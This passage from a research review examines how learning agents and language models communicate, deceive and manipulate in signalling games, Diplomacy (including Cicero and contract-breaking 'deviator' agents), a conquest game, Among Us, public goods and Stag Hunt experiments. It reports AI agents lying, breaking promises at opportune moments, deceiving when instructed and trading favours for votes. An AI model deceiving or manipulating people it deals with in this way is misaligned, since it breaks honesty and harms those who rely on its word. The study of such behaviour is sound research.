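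The learned behaviour roughly followed these incentives. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more, and that partly competing agents could develop a code using only standard learning methods.

They also separate communication from manipulation, and the circle shows why a lie alone does not distinguish the two. Suppose b is 60° and the receiver has learned to trust the sender's reports. The sender then starts reporting a point 60° behind its real target. The receiver adds 60°, as usual, and lands on the sender's target, so the sender loses nothing and the receiver loses 60°, which is still less than the 90° it would lose in silence. With b at 120°, the same lie makes the receiver lose 120°, which is manipulation by the definition used here. The lie works only until the receiver learns to correct for the shift or ignore the messages.

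Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the bargaining game but could not reproduce the earlier results, so the figures in the table warrant some caution. When they changed the rule for ending a negotiation, self-interested agents did learn to use cheap talk. They concluded that a code emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it. The symbols in the original experiment were therefore adequate for communication, and the selfish agents' failure to communicate depended on the rules of the game.

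### Messages that influence nobody

Positive signalling is a link between an agent's messages and what it sees or does. An experimenter who finds it still has to check for positive listening. Lowe and colleagues count an agent as listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than a blank would. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand, and rightly, because an odd reaction to one rare symbol would satisfy it.

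The agents in Lowe and colleagues' experiment sent informative signals but ignored the ones they received. In each round, both agents saw a new table of random payoffs, sent each other one symbol and then moved at the same time. The researchers measured how much an agent's symbol revealed about its own next move, on a scale where 0 means nothing. In games with two moves per player, the agents scored 0.202, against 0.001 for random symbols, which looks like communication.

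They then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random symbol, so messages could not help either agent. The score was 0.198, practically the same as before. The pattern arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its move and its symbol. Those layers have to sort situations by the move that suits them, so any output connected to them tends to vary with the planned move. Even when the researchers left the symbol output untrained, the score was 0.171. It dropped to 0.028 when they used a separate network for messages.

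The symbols carried information, but it was of little use to the receivers because they already had it. Both players could see the payoffs, and a program that predicted an agent's move from the payoffs did about as well without the message as with it.

To measure listening directly, the experimenter keeps the game fixed, feeds the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how likely each action becomes. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the causal influence of communication. In bits, it is

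I = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a|m) log₂ [p(a|m) / p(a)],

where p(m) is how often the sender sends message m in that situation, p(a|m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after m, and p(a) is the average of p(a|m) over the sender's messages. The experimenter computes I for each game and then averages over many games.

Suppose the sender uses two symbols, X and Y, equally often. The receiver cooperates with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y, so on average it cooperates half the time. Each symbol then contributes equally, and

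I = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

The value of I would be 0 if the receiver cooperated equally often after both symbols, and 1 bit, the maximum for two symbols, if it always cooperated after X and never after Y.

Averaging the receiver's behavior across games before applying the formula can hide the effect of the messages. Suppose that in half of the games the payoffs make the opposite reaction sensible, and the receiver cooperates with probability 0.1 after X and 0.9 after Y. An experimenter who pools all the games finds that the receiver cooperates half the time after either symbol and concludes that the messages have no effect, even though the formula gives 0.53 bits in each game.

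Lowe and colleagues published their values on a shifted scale, where no influence corresponds to the natural logarithm of the number of symbols (1.386 for four symbols). Their agents averaged 1.408 in the smallest games and were at the no-influence value in the largest.

A high value doesn't mean the receiver benefits. A receiver that acts on every false promise can score as high as one that acts on true ones, so a test for manipulation must also measure the receiver's payoffs.

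### Replacing a symbol

A cruder check is to change part of a message after training and see whether the receiver does worse. Słowik, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication*, using a cooperative game where a listener had to pick out an object from a three-symbol description. They replaced the first symbol with each of the other nine in the vocabulary and left the second and third unchanged. For messages that originally began with symbol 0, the listener had found the right object 39.2% of the time, and every replacement lowered its accuracy. The same happened for every other original first symbol, so the listener was using the first symbol.

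Part of the fall may occur, though, because a replacement can produce a combination that the speaker never sends, and networks often respond badly to unfamiliar input. Lowe and colleagues make this objection to the common shortcut of training agents with a channel and then blanking it out, since the agents may fail simply because blanks never occurred in training. Lowe and colleagues recommend training separate agents with and without the channel. In a replacement test, swapping in a complete message that the same speaker sent about another object would help.

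Message length is a poor substitute for any of these checks. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that learning senders tend to fill the channel because receivers find longer messages easier to tell apart. A sender can therefore use the channel's full length while conveying little information.

### Recent work on learners with opposing interests

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) found mostly negative results for cheap talk between self-interested agents. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) report a more encouraging result from economics in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, which puts a learning sender into the Crawford–Sobel game. For every combination of state and message, the sender keeps an estimate of its payoff. After each round, it moves the estimate for that state and message a small step towards the payoff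 it just got (5% of the way in their simulations). It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state and occasionally tries one at random. The receiver always knows the sender's current rule and makes the best reply to it, rather than learning by trial and error.

With no conflict of interest and 21 possible states, every one of their simulated senders achieved at least 98% of the gain that full honesty would bring. Even senders that started with meaningless messages reached this level, because any accidental link between a state and a message is rewarded and grows stronger. But no sender stayed fully honest, even when it started that way. A sender's random experiments make the receiver discount every message a little, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

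Calvano and colleagues proved that when the players' interests conflict, the sender never settles on a stable code. In their simulations, the sender used one message for the highest states and reported the lower ones almost exactly, but the meanings of the messages kept shifting. A sender in one of these lower states always gains by using the message for the state just above, so the receiver adjusts, and the sender then starts exaggerating again. Both players nevertheless did better than in the best equilibrium of the original theory, which was possible because the limit that conflict of interest sets on communication applies only to stable codes.

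We can learn little about manipulation from this result, because a receiver that always knows the sender's rule can't lose on average by listening. A receiver that noticed the inflation late would act on outdated meanings and might lose. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both sides learn and still communicate plenty of information.

Evidence on learned deception is thinner. According to *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), earlier studies of it among reinforcement learners typically used environments where agents could do little to influence each other. *Evolving Deception* (2026) sets up a stronger conflict, in which two language models bid for the same client's job. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule, and revises its strategy from one contest to the next. The bidders learn when to misuse ordinary language,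 which the client already understands, so they don't need to invent a code. Developers of such systems usually don't want private codes anyway because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, they want people to be able to read what the agents write.

### When no code emerges

Agents may fail to develop a code because it wouldn't raise their scores, because the receiver already has the information, or because training didn't find a code that would have raised their scores. The bargaining experiment is a clear example of the third. Prosocial pairs scored 0.99 with symbols alone but 0.92 with symbols and proposals. An extra channel can't hurt players who choose well, because they can ignore it. Cao and colleagues suspected that training had got stuck on the easier proposal channel.

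Starting the agents off with a working code can help explain why they failed to learn one earlier. If they keep it, the earlier agents failed because their search didn't find a working code. If they drop it, the cause may be the incentives or the training method, and a second run in which the agents share interests helps to decide which. Calvano and colleagues' senders drifted away from full honesty even when honesty was in everyone's interest.

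Such a failure therefore sets no upper limit on what a channel allows. It is especially weak evidence about language models, which share the meanings of words and numbers before the game begins and so can use a narrow channel without inventing a code.

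## Diplomacy and other alliance games, from silence to free text

Players of the board game Diplomacy can negotiate in an existing language instead of inventing a code. Researchers have run the game with no messages, with formal offers, and with unrestricted conversation.

### One board, several channels

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who gets 18 of them wins outright. Each army or fleet can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Support matters because all units are equally strong. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in, but if a second red unit in Picardy supports the one in Burgundy,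 red takes Paris. Players seldom have enough units in the right places to make much progress alone, so they need their neighbours' help.

Before each round of moves, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules, under which no agreement is binding. England can promise to support Germany and then attack it in the same turn. Germany must submit its own orders before it finds out, and can judge the promise only by England's words and past conduct.

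Diplomacy players call the messages they send each other "press." In no-press games they submit orders without exchanging messages, in structured press they communicate in a formal language, and in full press they write whatever they like. The board, the legal moves and the winning condition are the same in all three, so an experimenter can change the communication channel without changing anything else.

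Only one player can win a game, so seven equally good players each win about one game in seven, or 14.3%, whether they all talk or all stay silent. Opening the channel to seven copies of one program would therefore not change the average win rate, even if the messages changed how they played. For this reason, experimenters usually give the channel to only some players. When those players win more often, the others win less often, so two allies who keep every promise to each other can still harm the other five.

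### A formal language for offers

The best-known structured press is the language of the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), which Andrew Rose and David Norman published in 2002 so that programs could negotiate with each other. An English offer to help Germany into Sweden looks like this:

`SND (GER) (PRP (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE)))`

SND (GER) addresses the message to Germany, PRP marks it as a proposal, and XDO introduces the proposed order, which is for the English fleet in Norway to support the German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden. Germany can accept by returning the proposal with YES in front of it, or refuse with REJ.

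DAIDE has numbered levels, and each level includes everything below it. Level 0 is silence. At level 10, players can propose peace, a draw or an alliance against named powers. Level 20 adds proposals about particular orders, so the message above is legal at level 20 and higher. Higher levels add, among other things, ways to divide up the supply centres, accusations, conditional offers (level 100) and explanations (level 130). Free text has its own level, 8000.

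Higher levels increase capacity and add new ways to influence another player. A level-20 player can offer a deal and then break it, but can't give a reason for the offer or say what will happen if the other side refuses.

### Contracts that players have to keep

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) designed their own communication channels. They started from agents that had learned no-press Diplomacy by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning. They froze both networks and added a negotiation step before each turn.

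In their Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace for one turn. Neither side may enter a province that the other occupies or a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. A turn of negotiation works like this:

1. Each agent simulates the coming turn many times, with everyone moving freely, and averages its estimated chance of winning.
2. For each other player, it replaces the simulated moves that would break the peace between the two of them and takes the average again.
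3. If peace improves its own chances, it proposes peace to that player.
4. If both players propose peace, they are bound by it. Otherwise neither is.

An agent can only propose or stay silent, so the channel carries one bit to each of six players per turn.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed contracts, which fix the orders of every unit on both sides for one turn. If two players have five units each and every unit has about ten possible orders, one contract picks out one of 10¹⁰ plans, which takes about 33 bits. Negotiation has these steps:

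1. For each other player, the agent samples promising moves for both sides and combines them into joint plans.
2. It estimates how much each plan would raise each side's chance of winning compared with having no deal, and multiplies the two gains.
3. It offers each player the plan with the highest product.
4. Each agent looks at all the offers it has made or received and chooses one partner.
5. Two agents have a contract only if they choose each other and settle on the same plan.

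Multiplying the gains favours balanced deals. Suppose one player has a 15% chance of winning without a deal and the other has 10%. A plan that raises these chances to 22% and 11% scores 7 × 1 = 7, while one that raises them to 18% and 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agent offers the second plan, although it adds less in total, because the other side is more likely to accept it. The agents also account for the deals each side could make with other players, because these alternatives let a partner demand a larger gain.

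Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones and ran 10,000 games for each mix. Negotiators using peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents, and those using full plans won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

Most of the 2.49 ratio between the negotiators' win rate and the silent player's comes from the silent player's loss. If six agents negotiate, one is silent and every game has one winner, the ratio implies that each negotiator wins 15.6% of games and the silent agent 6.3%. Compared with the 14.3% each would win in an all-silent game, that is a gain of little more than one percentage point for each negotiator and a loss of eight for the silent agent.

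The larger effect of full plans may not be due only to their higher capacity, because the protocols also differ in other ways. An agent can make peace with several players at once but can agree on a full plan with only one, and the two kinds of agent search for deals differently. Kramár and colleagues add that some contract other than peace might have made the simpler protocol more effective.

### Agents that break their word

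In these games the agents could not break a contract, so accepting one was not cheap talk. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break theirs. A Simple Deviator accepts contracts and then plays as if it had accepted none. A Conditional Deviator simulates the coming turn, assuming its partner will keep the contract, and picks the best move for itself. Contracts with full plans are especially useful to it because they specify where each of the partner's units will go.

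Both kinds of deviator beat agents that always kept their contracts, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents. If a lone deviator won just twice as often as each of its six partners, it would win 25% of the games and each partner would win 12.5%, less than the 14.3% they would average in silence. This is manipulation as defined here, and the one-bit peace channel was enough to allow it. However, the victims were easy to exploit because Kramár and colleagues had programmed them to treat every contract as binding, even with a partner that had betrayed them many times.

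Two kinds of defensive agent do react to betrayal. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with a player that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the betrayer lose. They normally choose the move that gives them the best chance of winning, but after a betrayal they maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the betrayer's, and α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance and the betrayer 15%, while another would give them 18% and 8%. The scores are 5 and 10, so the agent picks the second move and gives up two points of its own to take seven from the betrayer.

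Refusing to deal greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and sanctions reversed it when most of the players were Sanctioning Agents. But the deviators in these tests broke contracts for the slightest gain, which provoked punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from betrayal is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate. They tuned both thresholds for play against six Sanctioning Agents.

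The best version won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with full plans. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. With peace contracts, it first broke one on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but the betrayal can't fully explain that rate, because it waited until its rivals were weak before breaking one.

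Almost every message from this agent was truthful, but its honesty was part of a strategy to betray the others at the best moment, so a low rate of broken promises doesn't rule out manipulation. The harm in this case was tiny, since a 1.7% advantage for one player takes less than a twentieth of a percentage point from each of the other six. The protection that punishment provides may not last, because punishing also hurts the agent that does it. Kramár and colleagues found that agents that kept learning would have some incentive to stop punishing.

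### Cicero

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero became the first to play full-press Diplomacy well against people. It combines a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which Brown and colleagues trained further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. The planner chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and the language model then writes a message that fits those moves. Filters discard messages that don't match the plan or seem unlikely to get the other player to make moves that help Cicero.

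Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who played several games. Its opponents did not know it was a program.

Cicero's wins don't prove that it mastered negotiation, though many readers took them as proof. A program that plans better than its opponents will win many games even if its messages don't influence them. Programs already played the silent version of Diplomacy at expert level, as Brown and colleagues noted, and Cicero's planner came from that work.

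### Cicero with its messages cut down

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's talk from its planning. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. In each game, three copies chosen at random could send messages and the other four could not. The three had one of the following channels, for 60 games each:

- Free text, as in the original program.
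- Only messages about game actions, with everything else blocked.
- Random messages from old human games. These matched the sender, the recipient and the year of the game but had nothing to do with the position on the board, so they served as placebo messages.

The action-only channel gave the best result, but it added only 0.2 supply centres compared with the placebo of random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither real channel differed reliably from the placebo. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres.

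In these games, the content of the messages had little effect on how well the senders did. A moderate effect is still possible, since 0.9 centres would be nearly a fifth of the average player's 4.9. Copies of the same program may also have little useful information to exchange, because each can roughly predict what the others will do. A causal influence test would show more directly whether the messages a copy received changed what it did.

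Kramár and colleagues' negotiators gained far more from a channel that carried one bit per partner than Cicero did from free text. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different agents and scores. Still, enforcement may well have mattered more than the freedom to say anything, since a binding contract guarantees what each side will do, while Cicero has to estimate how reliable a message is.

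### Comparing messages with moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether messages changed what players did by comparing what they said with the orders they gave. So that a program could make the comparison, they converted the messages into abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. For example, "I'll move to Sweden" becomes a move with a unit, a starting point and a destination.

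Annotators first translated 8,878 messages and parts of messages by hand. About half (4,412) didn't mention moves or agreements. Only 598 contained all the details, and the remaining 3,868 left something out, such as which unit would move or what exactly the player was agreeing to. People leave these details out because their partner can see the board. DAIDE can't represent such gaps because its grammar requires every slot to be filled. The notation can, and it also has terms for threats, warnings and betrayal.

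Wongkamjan and colleagues then trained a program to do the translation. Its agreement with the human annotators, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 22.8 before training on Diplomacy messages to 66.6 afterward. Part of the improvement came from giving the program each message's sender and recipient and replacing pronouns with country names.

The comparison needs three records for each player and turn: the moves planned before any talk, the moves mentioned in messages, and the final orders. Cicero's planned moves are in its logs. Human players had to enter theirs before negotiations opened. Let I be a player's set of initial plans, F the set of final orders and a some action. Then

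- the player has broken a commitment if they agreed to do a, and a is not in F;
- someone has persuaded the player if they suggested a, a is in F, and a was not in I.

Suppose Germany plans to move its fleet to the North Sea, but England suggests Sweden instead and offers to support the move. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but then attacks the English in Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

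Both definitions produce false positives. A player may make a promise in good faith and then break it to fend off an unexpected threat, without having lied. A player may also switch to a suggested move for another reason, such as news from a third player. An experimenter could correct for the second problem by withholding some suggestions and counting how often the player makes those moves anyway.

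The definitions also miss deception that doesn't name a move. When a player proposes a lasting alliance while preparing an attack, the program has no stated move to compare with the player's orders. Neither definition considers whether the receiver gained or lost, so a persuaded player may have been either helped or manipulated.

Experts checked the program on about 4,800 messages. They found 28 broken commitments. The program had caught 20 of these and wrongly flagged 19 other messages. It did better on persuasion, where 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 72% of the real cases.

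### Twenty wins in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other places. This time the people knew they were playing against a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

Cicero was clearly better than the human players, but this result is less one-sided than it sounds because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, or 59%. If Cicero had been no better than the people, it would still have won about 14 games. Each copy won about 20% of the time, while the human players won at most 4 times in 69 places, or about 6%.

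Cicero was not especially persuasive. Cicero and the human players each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, and the table shows how often the receiver took them up.

| Sender | Receiver | Suggestions that changed the receiver's move |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

These rates and the number of messages imply that Cicero changed a human player's move about 60 times in all, or two to three times per game. This figure includes moves the player might have made anyway. People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people.

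The human players may have ignored good suggestions because they came from Cicero, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that its messages were worse. The players were looking for the program and got better at recognising it as the game went on. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people, and lied to it more often than to each other. But Cicero seems to have been the more reliable partner. The detector found broken commitments in 0.8% of its messages to people and in 1.5% of the messages between people, although the detector's many false alarms make the difference uncertain.

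Cicero's lead over human players varied greatly between powers. It averaged 7.9 centres as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, but only 4.1 as Italy, where people averaged 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero when they play powers that need careful coordination of armies and fleets. There were few games, and the powers were unevenly spread among the human players, so this is only a guess.

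A high win rate would be evidence of persuasion only if it fell when the channel closed. The 24 games had no silent version, and in the games between copies of Cicero, meaningful messages gave no measurable advantage over random ones. Cicero's low success rate at persuading people also suggests that its messages contributed little to its 20 wins. It probably won because it planned its moves better. Wongkamjan and colleagues intended to test this more directly with further games in which Cicero could send people only information about moves.

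### A conquest game with less planning

Good planning can hide the effect of talk, so later designers have tried to make planning matter less. O'Neill and colleagues say they built their conquest game, which has four players and only 12 territories, for this reason. They tried closing the channel for one language model, and also leaving it open but changing the model's instructions on how to use it. The table gives the win rates over 162 starting positions.

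| Change for one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more military support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

The one-opponent instruction was a weak restriction. It only reduced the average number of negotiating partners from 1.51 to 1.20, and the drop in the win rate could be due to chance. The other three instructions raised the win rate by about as much as closing the channel lowered it, without changing what the channel could carry. An experimenter who tested only the default behaviour would have underestimated how much an agent could gain from this channel.

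Instructing the models to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%, according to O'Neill and colleagues, who relied on the models' private reasoning to identify deception. The share of agreements that the models kept fell much less, from 70.6% to 62.2%. Apparently the models misled their partners mostly about other things, such as their secret objectives, or chose carefully which promises to break.

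The deceiver's extra wins look like manipulation, but the win rates don't show whether those wins came at the expense of the players who believed the lies or of bystanders. The instruction may also have made the model play more ruthlessly on the board. Giving the same instruction to a model with no communication channel would show how much of the gain depended on talk.

### Among Us, where the channel stayed open

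In the party game Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who secretly kill the crewmates. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss who is guilty and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the language model Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-only games in groups of four to eight. Every meeting had three rounds of free-text discussion before the vote. They varied the number of crewmates and impostors but kept the communication channel the same.

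The number of ejections predicted who would win, unsurprisingly, since ejecting impostors is one way to win. Neither the number of discussions nor the length of the messages predicted the winner. The impostors rarely told outright lies. Milkowski and Weninger had another language model classify the deceptive statements, and it labeled 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal remarks) and only 2.2% as falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no type of deception predicted victory.

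Talk may still have made a difference. Meetings happen because somebody has died or become suspicious, so games with many discussions may already have been going badly for the crew, which could hide a real benefit of talking. The impostors' vagueness might also have prevented votes against them, but comparing games that all allow discussion can't show this. Holding some meetings with a vote and no discussion would test it. The results also come from a single small model, which is much less capable than the ones in the conquest game.

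### Public and private messages

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) varied the communication channel in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five copies of a language model each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. Each token a player contributes returns 0.32 tokens to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes.

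Seyedin and colleagues ran this game with six models under four conditions: no communication, public messages only, private messages only, and both. They counted a player as cooperating in a round if it contributed anything. Average cooperation was 59% with no communication, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages only or both. Grok 3's cooperation rose from 4.5% without communication to 95% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already contributed in every round, but public messages raised its contribution from 10 tokens to 20.

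Private messages seemed to reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation, from 55.5% in silent play to 31.5%. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the drop to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. The result is shaky because the same model cooperated 96% of the time in a separate experiment that also had no messages and no manager. The two measurements of silent play differ by more than the supposed effect of the private channel, and each figure rests on only five games. Audience size may also explain part of the difference between public and private messages, since a player could send only one private message per round, to one other player, while a public message reached all four.

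Qwen Plus sometimes lied through the channel. When both kinds of message were allowed, it cooperated 62% of the time, and about a fifth of its promises were false, meaning that its contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%.

Lies of this kind count as manipulation only if enough players tell them. Suppose five players would each contribute nothing in silence and keep their 20 tokens. If all five promise to give everything and one lies, the four honest players still get 25.6 tokens each, while the liar gets 45.6. The honest players have been deceived, but they are better off than in silence. If two players lie, the three honest ones get 19.2 tokens each, slightly less than in silence, so the lies count as manipulation.

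In other versions of the game, one player acts as a manager who can reward and punish the others, and the group elects the manager every five rounds. Seyedin and colleagues kept both kinds of message open and added a salary of 5 tokens per round for the manager. Only Claude and Qwen used private messages to trade favours for votes without the salary, but Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok also did so once it was added. GPT-4o was the only model that never did. Both sides kept their word in 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to outcome.

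## Language models limited to one word

Free text and detailed contracts let players work out a joint plan. A player with a single word can do little more than name a move or appeal for trust. In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, one word per player was still enough to raise cooperation in mixed groups from 0% to 96.7%. (The abstract that Madmoun and Lahlou published in conference proceedings in March 2026 gives 48.3%. That is half of the figure in their latest version, so they may have changed how they count.)

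### Mixed groups and same-family pairs

The models soon settled on naming the move. The word "stag" appeared in 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some models began with "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", but these worked less well, probably because they don't identify the sender's move. One word from a large vocabulary can carry about 15 bits, but the players mostly used it to name one of two moves, which takes 1 bit.

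Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups of two pairs, each pair drawn from one model family. With the channel closed, these groups cooperated 52.2% of the time and averaged 17.9 points over three rounds, with a standard deviation of 11.8. With one word each, they cooperated every time, and every player finished with the full 30 points.

Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family share habits that help them coordinate. The behavior of a single family could also produce these figures. The prompt for the silent game doesn't identify the other models, so a player has no information about whether any of them is from its own family. Suppose one of the four families always hunts hare in the silent game, while the other three start with stag. Every mixed group would include the hare-hunting family and fail. Three of the six possible pairs of families exclude it, so half of the paired groups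 would succeed. That is close to 52.2%, and it would also explain the wide spread in scores.

This explanation assumes that the percentages count whole groups and that all six combinations were about equally common. If it is right, the word may have had to change the choice of only one of the four models. Because all four must hunt stag for the group to succeed, one player's switch can turn failure into success, so we can't infer how many players the messages influenced from the jump from 0% to 96.7%.

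### More cooperation, lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried the one-word channel in a public goods game, where the players' interests conflict. As in Seyedin and colleagues' game, each player receives 20 tokens per round, and contributions to the common pool are multiplied by 1.6. But only four players share the pool, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to its contributor. The players then see what everyone gave and can spend tokens to punish each other. Each token spent removes three from the target.

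In another version, the program multiplies the pool by 4 instead of 1.6.

| Multiplier | Channel | Share of tokens contributed | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Closed | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | One word | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | Closed | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | One word | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, talk raised contributions but payoffs fell by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled a willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

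This could happen in principle. If nobody punishes, players earn an average of 20 + 12c tokens per round, where c is the share they contribute. Raising c from 48% to 71% therefore earns each player about 2.8 more tokens per round. Each token spent on punishment takes three more from the target, destroying four in total, so the whole gain disappears if each player spends 0.7 more tokens per round on punishment.

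However, the payoffs in the table don't seem to come from games of the same length. With a multiplier of 4, players who contribute everything earn 80 tokens per round, or 800 over the ten rounds that the rules specify. The reported payoff of 480.0 equals exactly six rounds of earnings. The silent groups must have played longer, because at a contribution rate of 55% they could earn at most 53 tokens per round, or 318 in six rounds, and they earned 457.9.

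If the talking groups at the lower multiplier also played six rounds and the silent groups played ten, talk raised the payoff per round from 18.4 tokens to 21.3, and punishment cost each player about 7.3 tokens per round with or without talk. If both played ten rounds, talk more than doubled the cost of punishment, to 15.8 tokens per round. The first case looks more likely, and it would mean that total payoffs fell only because the talking groups played fewer rounds. The silent baseline is also uncertain, because the same four models averaged 211.7 tokens in another set of silent ten-round games in the study.

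The higher multiplier changes both the stakes and the incentives. Each token now returns one token to its contributor, so a player loses nothing by contributing and has no reason to break a promise to contribute unless it is trying to finish ahead of the others. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this version with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview), and cooperation rose from 0% to 100%.

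Even a real fall in the average payoff wouldn't be evidence of manipulation, because all four players both send and receive messages. If everyone loses, nobody has profited from the messages. To find manipulation, an experimenter would have to compare the payoffs of players who kept their word with those of players who didn't.

### A player who says "stag" and hunts hare

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added a liar to the four-player Stag Hunt. The title refers to the Byzantine generals problem, the computer science problem of how a group can reach agreement when some members may behave arbitrarily. They ran 720 trials of five rounds each, using six model families in three line-ups.

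The liar is a script that always broadcasts "stag" and always hunts hare. At the start of a trial, the program picks one of the four players at random and replaces its answers with the script's for the whole game. The other players see every past word and move. They are called honest here, although nothing forces them to be. The table gives the percentage of honest players who hunted stag in each round, for the line-up that Madmoun and Lahlou used.

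| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One constant liar | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two constant liars | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One liar who defects half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

Without a liar, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou found a rate of 96.7% with the same models and payoffs, so the benefit of the one-word message varies with details such as the number of rounds. With one or two constant liars, the rate was 0%. The rules guarantee this result, because a hunt needs all four players and a constant liar never joins. El Mir and colleagues present it as a sign of how fragile coordination is, but we can only learn how the honest players responded by looking at their individual choices.

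In a game with a lower threshold, the group can succeed despite some defections. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model play a Stag Hunt that succeeds if at least three players hunt stag. The players reported their moves in turn, each with a one-sentence justification. The program secretly reversed some players' moves, both in the report that the others read and in the game itself. When it reversed the moves of four of the five players, only 12% of hunts succeeded, whereas 78% would have succeeded with the moves the players originally chose.

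Most of that collapse was therefore mechanical. The players became somewhat less willing to hunt stag as the false reports multiplied, but the change was much smaller than one would infer from the success rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of misleading communication, because that would require a version that falsifies the report without changing the move.

### Models that stop cooperating and models that persist

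In the games with one constant liar, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in every trial where they were honest players. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. In the second round of one game, Mixtral reasoned that a player who had said "stag" but hunted hare would probably do it again, so hare was the safe choice. In another game, after four failed hunts, Qwen took the latest cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again.

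The models that stopped cooperating earned 2.42 points per round, and those that persisted earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues call this gap an alignment tax, meaning the points that models lose by being cooperative. But with a constant liar in the group, hunting hare always earns 3 points and hunting stag always earns 0, so the averages only reflect how often each kind of model hunted hare (about 81% and 15% of rounds). El Mir and colleagues also say they can't tell whether training, model size or something else causes the split.

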